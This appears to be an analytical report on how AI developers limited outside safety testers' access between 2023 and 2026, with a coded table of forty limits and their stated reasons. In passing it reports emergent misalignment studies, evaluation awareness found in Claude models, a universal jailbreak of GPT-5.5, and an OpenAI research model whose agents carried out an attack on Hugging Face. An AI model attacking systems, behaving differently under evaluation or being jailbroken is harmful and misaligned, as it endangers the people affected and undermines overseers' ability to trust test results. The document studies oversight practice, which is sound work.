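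The gap may be wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

But safety researchers often don't use the models in these comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B came out in July 2024, and the August 2026 study of safety and language still used it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed as heavily as OpenAI's gpt-oss, it would take up roughly 580 gigabytes and need eight high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. For a lab with one such chip, the practical gap is closer to two years than to three months.

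Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 in GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and in an open model. The effect is therefore not limited to open models, and researchers were able to discover it through a closed interface.

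*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* looked for the effect in 12 open models by comparing versions trained on secure and insecure code. For 11 of them, researchers repeated the training from a second random starting point. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect clearly both times. The two gpt-oss models showed no significant effect, although OpenAI made both them and GPT-4o. A researcher who had access only to gpt-oss might have concluded that OpenAI's models don't show the effect.

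Two studies of the same open model can disagree. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on insecure code made Llama-3.3-70B score slightly worse on alignment in one run and slightly better in the other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* ranks the same model second among eight models in susceptibility to misalignment. The second study averaged over several training datasets and kinds of bad behavior, which may explain the difference. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run both procedures to check.

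*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found that training made all eight models less coherent. Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible, had one of the largest drops, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been a loss of ability.

Studies of evaluation awareness carry over better to frontier models, at least in part. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* compared models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and found that awareness grew predictably with size. It could not test whether this held in the most advanced models, because many of those offer only black-box access. Anthropic's staff have since found evaluation awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This confirms that frontier models have it too, but not that it grows with size in the same way. To test that, outsiders would need to know the sizes of closed models.

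Findings about safeguards are the hardest to carry over from open models to closed ones. A closed product usually has filters around it, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can remove them, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. A jailbreak that works on Llama may reveal a weakness in how companies train models to refuse, but a filter might still stop it in Claude.

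Developers of open models also disclose little about their safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked at ten of the most downloaded open models from 2025. Developers of six reported filtering or selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training to make safeguards harder to remove. Some may have used safeguards without reporting them, which makes it even harder to tell how their models differ from closed ones.

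Testing more open models helps, but wouldn't settle the matter. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that companies and labs build models for their own purposes, so the available ones are not a representative sample of possible models. Access to closed models also would not solve the problem of judging whether an explanation of a model's internals is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, counts evaluation methods among the field's most pressing open problems.

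### What outsiders could check about gpt-oss

gpt-oss probably gives outsiders their best view of how an OpenAI reasoning model works. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company taught it to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3. Users can read the reasoning in full, which OpenAI allows only selected testers to do with its closed models. The larger version fits on a single high-end chip. METR tested it in autumn 2025, in the same period as two closed Claude models and Kimi K2 Thinking.

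The outside review of OpenAI's risk assessment before the release was much more restricted. Reviewers could suggest additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, but only ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should publish the weights.

Reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI acted on 11. One recommendation was to double-check a test of whether the model could fix errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran it on all the models. The correction mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so this one was especially important for deciding whether a model counted as "High" risk.

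METR also asked what results would put a model in that category. OpenAI replied that it decided by "a holistic process". It later said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. METR had originally mentioned how the published paper differed from an earlier draft on this point, but removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

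Publishing the gpt-oss weights therefore let outsiders check only part of OpenAI's risk assessment. They can run the models however they like, but they can't tell whether OpenAI applied its own threshold correctly.

OpenAI also withheld the versions it had fine-tuned to be dangerous. A university lab's failure to make its own would be weaker evidence of safety than a failure by OpenAI, which had used what it called its "field-leading training stack". SecureBio did get to test one of the dangerous versions, which generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek model on biological tasks but remained below o3.

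### Security and the supply of open models

Independent researchers depended on open models long before labs tightened their security. Miller and colleagues write that the most advanced models have been closed since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They attribute the API limits on closed models to worries about intellectual property, competitiveness and revenue. Researchers' dependence on open models is therefore weak evidence that recent security measures have reduced scrutiny.

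More recently, researchers seem to have lost access to token probabilities for newer OpenAI models. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes GPT-4.1, from April 2025, as the last OpenAI series whose token probabilities were available through the API when the paper was written. The timing fits tighter security, but OpenAI could also have wanted to protect commercial secrets, or seen less demand for probabilities from users of reasoning models.

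Fear of theft can't explain a developer's hesitation to publish weights, since publishing makes them available to everyone. OpenAI's stated concern in the gpt-oss model card is misuse, because it can no longer add safeguards or revoke access after a release. The concern is realistic. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 found that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them.

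Meta has become less reliable as a source of open models. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), it moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark, which it promised to open but had not by September 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures how widely people use open models, describes Llama as stagnating while Qwen's lead grows. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year.

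Limits on Chinese models would therefore harm research more now than in 2023. By Raschka's measure, researchers who could use only American open models would be about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. They would also lose Qwen's small models, which suit labs with little hardware. Gemma and gpt-oss could replace some of them, but researchers would have fewer model families in which to check whether a result holds.

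Developers could make a less severe change and keep publishing weights but under stricter licences, as RedMonk notes Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Whether that hampers safety research depends on the terms, since a licence aimed at commercial rivals might not affect a university.

Under either change, researchers could keep working on the Llama and Qwen models they have already downloaded, because nobody can recall those files. But these models would fall further behind the closed ones every month.

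## Why developers limited access: security, commerce or schedule

Developers gave security as the reason for 6 of 40 documented limits on outside scrutiny between March 2023 and November 2026, and gave no reason for 17. A stated reason can be false or incomplete, so it has to be compared with what the developer did.

### Forty limits and their stated reasons

Each row in the table below is one limit that a developer placed on one group of outsiders in one engagement or release. A limit qualifies if a developer, tester or news outlet documented it well enough to identify the company, the people affected and a rough date. Testing windows count only if they were shorter than ten working days. UK AISI's two-month pause in its riskiest cyber tests doesn't count, because AISI made that decision itself.

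Each row lists the reason the developer gave, either directly or as relayed by a tester or reporter. "Intellectual property" and the fear of helping other AI developers are coded "ambiguous", since a company might be guarding against thieves, reckless rivals or ordinary competitors. Each row has one code, even if the developer gave several reasons. For example, OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1-preview's reasoning, but only "competitive advantage" fits a category, so the row is coded by that reason.

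According to the *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the company, but without access to its internal Slack messages, according to a researcher in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

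| Date | Developer | Limit | Stated reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI | ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 | None given | OpenAI |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI | ARC did not have the final GPT-4 | None given | OpenAI |
| Mar 2024 | Anthropic | No Claude 3 for UK AISI before release | Staff or cost | Center for AI Safety |
| Apr 2024 | Meta | No unreleased models for UK AISI | Law or jurisdiction | Center for AI Safety |
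| Apr 2024 | OpenAI | No unreleased models for UK AISI | None given | Center for AI Safety |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | METR and Apollo assessed GPT-4o after its text launch | None given | *GPT-4o system card* |
| Sep 2024 | OpenAI | Six days with o1-preview for METR | None given | miclchen |
| Sep 2024 | OpenAI | Users could not read o1-preview's raw reasoning | Commercial confidentiality | OpenAI |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI | Seven days with an early GPT-4.5 for METR | None given | miclchen |
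| Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro for UK AISI only after release | None given | TIME |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | Outsiders reviewed risky fine-tuning of gpt-oss but did not repeat it | Staff or cost | OpenAI |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss reviewers could propose only work that fitted into 14 business days | Schedule | METR |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | METR cut reasoning extracts and other details about GPT-5 | None given | Sato |
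| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for UK AISI and Apollo | None given | miclchen |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | About a week with Claude Opus 4.5 for UK AISI and CAISI | None given | miclchen |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Short windows with Claude Opus 4.6 for three testers | None given | miclchen |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | METR had to be vaguer about Opus 4.6's scale and training | Commercial confidentiality | METR |
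| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | No Mythos Preview for most researchers | Misuse restriction | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | Eight days with GPT-5.5 for SecureBio | None given | miclchen |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | SecureBio's GPT-5.5 still had its refusal training | None given | SecureBio |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards | None given | Transformer |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 gave weakened answers about AI development | Ambiguous | Goldman |
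| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | No customer access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks | Law or jurisdiction | ERP Today |
| Jun 2026 | OpenAI | METR needed approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol | Ambiguous | METR |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Pause in outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Containment | Anthropic |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Public could not read most transcripts of Claude's attacks | Other: protecting victims | Anthropic |
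| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face investigators could not run the main model | Containment | METR |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Investigators could publish only 30 raw reasoning extracts | Ambiguous | METR |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Investigators could not publish how OpenAI trained and used the model | Ambiguous | METR |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Investigators lacked exact times for most actions | Staff or cost | METR |
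| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Investigation covered only June 26 to July 13 | Other: dates of the attack | METR |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Investigation left out safeguards and the role of training | None given | METR |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Three days with GPT-6 Astra for Apollo | None given | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's strongest hacking abilities only for a few partners | Misuse restriction | Fortune |
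| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | No Mythos 5.1 for UK AISI before release | None given | Ticong |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | No Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna for UK AISI before release | Law or jurisdiction | Kelly |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only for vetted users in two fields | Misuse restriction | Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | METR could not publish key evidence on the speed of AI research | Ambiguous | METR |
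| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | No general release of new frontier models | Misuse restriction | Amodei |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Limited staff contact and no Slack for embedded assessors | Other: no standards yet | NPR |

The totals are:

| Stated reason | Number of limits | Share of the 23 with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 17 | Not applicable |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 22% |
| Misuse restriction | 4 | 17% |
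| Staff or cost | 3 | 13% |
| Law or jurisdiction | 3 | 13% |
| Other | 3 | 13% |
| Containment | 2 | 9% |
| Commercial confidentiality | 2 | 9% |
| Schedule | 1 | 4% |
| Theft protection | 0 | 0% |

Six of the 23 stated reasons were about security, which here covers misuse restriction, containment and theft protection. The count would rise to 11 if every ambiguous reason were also about security. No developer cited theft of weights as a reason for any of the 40 limits, although most of the security work since 2023 has aimed to prevent it.

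The four misuse restrictions all concern who may use a model as a customer. Eight of the 40 limits affected customers or the general public, and the other 32 affected testers who worked with a company or wanted early access to a model. Security was the stated reason for only two of those 32, and both followed the break-ins of July 2026.

Developers now cite security more often as a reason for limiting access. They gave it for none of the 17 limits before April 2026 and for 6 of the 23 since then.

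These cases are not a random sample. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 38 of the 40, while Google and Meta have one each, probably because they have published less about outside testing. Six limits come from a single investigation. The totals also depend on how finely one divides the cases. For example, developers gave no reason for 10 of the 33 limits that remain when the seven short testing windows are excluded.

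A few codes are debatable. OpenAI said only that it had locked the Hugging Face model "following the incident", so containment is an inference from the timing. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 because of a government order, which counts as law, but the government was concerned about hacking. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice", which describes a hurried schedule but doesn't explain it.

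### Access before and after security tightened

Companies gave testers very different terms, so the fairest approach is to compare one tester's terms at one company over time. The table shows testing windows in working days.

| Tester and company | Security change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | Staff secrecy, reported July 2025 | 5 (o1-preview), 5 (GPT-4.5), 10 to 15 (o3) | 15 to 20 (GPT-5), about 10 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |
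| METR at Anthropic | Engineers moved to security, April 2026 | About 5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 10 (Opus 5.5) |
| UK AISI at Anthropic | Engineers moved to security, April 2026 | At most 5 (Sonnet 4.5), 6 to 8 (Opus 4.5), 3 (Opus 4.6) | 0 (Mythos 5.1), 0 (Opus 5.5) |

METR's testing windows grew longer at both companies. UK AISI lost its window, but probably not because of Anthropic's security work, since the institute was still testing Mythos 5 in July. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to wait on Opus 5.5, according to the Politico report that Kelly cites. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". Nobody has explained why the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1.

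Access also became deeper. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received final launch candidates, which ARC did not have for GPT-4. METR gained access to raw reasoning traces in the summer of 2025 and employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026.

Access did not generally fall after companies tightened security. It might have grown faster without the new measures, and no before-and-after comparison can rule that out. But better security helped make some of the new access possible, because a company has less reason to keep outsiders out when it can log everything they do on its equipment.

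The clear exception is Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests in the summer of 2026. The pause came right after a security failure in the same kind of test, and access returned within 39 days.

### Whether more secure labs share less

Theft protection does not seem to be the main obstacle to outside testing before a release. If it were, companies that publish their weights, and so have no need to protect them from theft, should give testers the most access, but the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers doesn't show this. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, both open-weight models. Z.ai, which also publishes weights, did report outside tests and set no limits on the number of queries.

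Among the closed developers, Anthropic has published the most about its security and has also given METR some of the deepest access on record. This shows that a company can do a lot on security and still give outsiders deep access. It doesn't prove that more secure labs share more, because outsiders can't rank the companies' actual security.

Google DeepMind was the only large developer to give UK AISI early access before the summer of 2024. Anthropic followed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, about two months after its co-founder had called such testing very difficult to implement. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move". Anthropic had announced no new security arrangement that made it possible, so the obstacle in March was more likely practical, as the company had said.

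### Whether a limit reduces the threat

Some limits protect a model far more than others. Testers who use an API never hold the weights, so shortening their access does almost nothing to prevent weight theft, though it does give attackers less time to steal a tester's login. Hurel and colleagues include stolen credentials and access that lasts too long among their seven categories of risk.

If the chance of such a theft is 1 in 1,000 on each working day, the risk is about 2% over 20 days and about 0.3% over three. A thief with the login could query the unreleased model until someone noticed. This would matter a good deal if the model had no safeguards. If it had the usual safeguards, the thief would gain little beyond what customers could buy a few weeks later.

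Charnock and colleagues seem to share this view of testing time. In their summary of drawbacks, they mention theft, tampering and leaks for deeper model access and more information, but the cost of supervising the tests and interference with release schedules for longer testing periods.

Limits on publication can protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but not the model's weights. A report with 100 reasoning extracts contains no more of the weights than one with 30, though a competitor might learn something from the other 70 about how the company trains its models.

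Who received access can also help show why a developer limited it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most researchers, saying it wanted to prevent cyberattacks, but gave it to about 50 organisations, including Google, which builds competing models. Anthropic evidently thought getting software fixed was worth the commercial risk. That fits its stated reason, since the partners maintain software that attackers would target. But the selection was uneven. In April, Transformer noted reports that the US National Security Agency was using the model while CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, lacked access.

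The limits on access to Mythos 5.1 are harder to explain on security grounds, because selected American organisations could use the model at launch and UK AISI could not. Anthropic might have lost confidence in the institute after the July incident, though neither has said so.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended after "broad internal deployment", while xAI and Z.ai said that outside tests of their models ended before such deployment. GPT-5 was therefore ready for wide use inside OpenAI before the outside tests were over, so the lack of a working model can't be why testers didn't start earlier.

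### Claude Opus 4.6 and the locked research model

These tests give very different results for two limits from 2026: the short time testers had with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's refusal to let investigators run the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

| Test | Short windows for Opus 4.6 | Locked research model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | None | Locked "following the incident" |
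| Did it follow a security change? | No obvious one | Yes, OpenAI announced it 15 days after the last serious attack |
| Does it reduce a threat? | Slightly | Yes, a model that nobody runs can't attack anyone |
| Who had what the outsiders lacked? | Anthropic's employees, at least | Nobody doing research, according to OpenAI |
| Did a safer setting lift it? | No published offer of one | No |

#### The short windows

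Anthropic's outside testers had about a week or less with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so access was already limited before Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, CAISI had a week and UK AISI had three working days. Security would explain that difference only if Anthropic trusted UK AISI less than CAISI, but it had given UK AISI eight days with Opus 4.5 three months earlier.

The launch schedule is the most likely reason Apollo's access was limited, though this is an inference. Apollo received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release and a second one two days later, which suggests that Anthropic was still finishing the model. A company can't give testers long with a late checkpoint unless it delays the launch.

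If scheduling also explains the other six short windows, it accounts for 8 of the 40 limits instead of 1. That would be more limits than any of the developers' stated reasons account for.

#### The locked model

OpenAI's explanation is much more credible. The lock came soon after the attack and reduced an obvious danger. It also applied to OpenAI's own researchers, though OpenAI was the investigators' only source for that. The company was otherwise fairly generous, inviting the investigators back twice and supplying more data on request.

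OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters off, and also provided a "rail-free" version, even though Sol had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The research model was probably more dangerous, since OpenAI called it "highly-persistent". But it was also unreleased, while anyone could buy Sol, so OpenAI could have had a commercial reason for treating the two models differently.

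OpenAI's redactions suggest a stronger commercial motive. According to METR's report on the investigation, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself, and again when it removed figures from a passage on the amount of data. Either detail seems unlikely to help someone steal a model, but a competitor might be able to infer something about training or how OpenAI runs its agents. In this investigation, OpenAI probably used "intellectual property" to mean commercial confidentiality, while the restrictions on access to the model itself were probably for containment.

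### When outsiders moved inside OpenAI

Bringing testers onto a company's premises addresses much of the risk of theft, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues recommend it. If security were the main obstacle to deep access, most limits should ease once testers work on site.

OpenAI's programme of November 2026 is a good test of whether security, commerce or schedule limited access. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations and set out protocols, including a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for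 behaviours such as deception. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Outsiders had been asking for this kind of access to closed models for years. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

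Depending on the assessment, the outsiders can also see source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than testers usually get before a launch. OpenAI therefore eased some limits in a safer setting but kept others. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

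A company could defend these limits on security grounds, because Slack contains secrets about many unrelated projects and the need-to-know rules for employees could reasonably apply to visitors. OpenAI instead told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is plausible for a pilot, but Anthropic had no standards to follow either when, a month earlier, it gave METR's team tools similar to those of its own risk staff.

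The pilot soon led to a dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The dispute matters because Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final checkpoint. If Apollo can examine only a small part of training, it could miss a similar problem elsewhere.

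### Why the count may understate security

Testers don't usually ask for what they expect a company to refuse. For example, no published account describes a tester asking for a closed frontier model's weights and being turned down. The risk of theft is the obvious reason nobody gets them, but without a request there is no refusal to count. Theft protection may have its largest effect by determining what companies offer to testers.

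Refusals to grant access can stay secret. OpenAI's agreements with testers make their own terms confidential, and a tester who hopes to work with a company again has little reason to publicise a rejected request. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about security, because admitting that they could not safely give outsiders access to a model's internals would show attackers where they were weak.

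Security can also contribute to limits that developers attribute to other causes. A company might truthfully say it lacked the skilled staff to set up secure access, though it would have needed fewer people if theft were not a concern.

Attackers have targeted outside testers. METR lost a large amount of credit when its API key was stolen in March 2026, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Anthropic gave METR more access in October, after METR had disclosed the incidents, though a cautious developer could have taken them as a reason to give it less.

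Security could account for at most 28 of the 40 limits, or 70%, if it was the real reason for every limit that developers left unexplained or explained ambiguously. But security is a poor explanation for the seven short testing windows in that total, and without them the figure is 21, or just over half. Even that figure assumes that security was behind every other unexplained limit, including Google's delay in giving UK AISI access and the gaps in the Hugging Face investigation. Security probably explains well under half of the limits in the table, though the table can't include requests that nobody made.

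### Why security may be a pretext

Security is a convenient reason for a company to give because it sounds responsible, outsiders can rarely check it, and asking for details can seem irresponsible. Altman made this accusation in April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. Transformer quotes him as saying that if a company wants a few trustworthy people to control AI, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that".

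Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a commercial interest in saying so. Five months later, OpenAI itself limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a handful of partners. UK AISI's tests had also confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so the danger was real even if the publicity helped Anthropic.

Limits that protect a company against rivals more clearly than against attackers are better evidence that security is a pretext. Anthropic weakened Fable's answers about AI development and removed much of METR's evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research, both times because of what other developers might do. Both decisions can be defended on safety grounds, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead would also have made them.

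Developers seldom cited security as their reason for limiting access, so it can seldom have been a pretext. In 2024 Anthropic said that early tests for UK AISI were hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to deal with testers in every country. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1-preview's reasoning. Companies that routinely used security as an excuse would have had good opportunities to do so in these cases. In the published cases, companies much more often gave no reason, which spared them from having to defend one.

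OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would make a pretext harder to maintain. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Readers still wouldn't see the missing evidence, but they would know that OpenAI had withheld it and how much it mattered to Apollo's conclusions.
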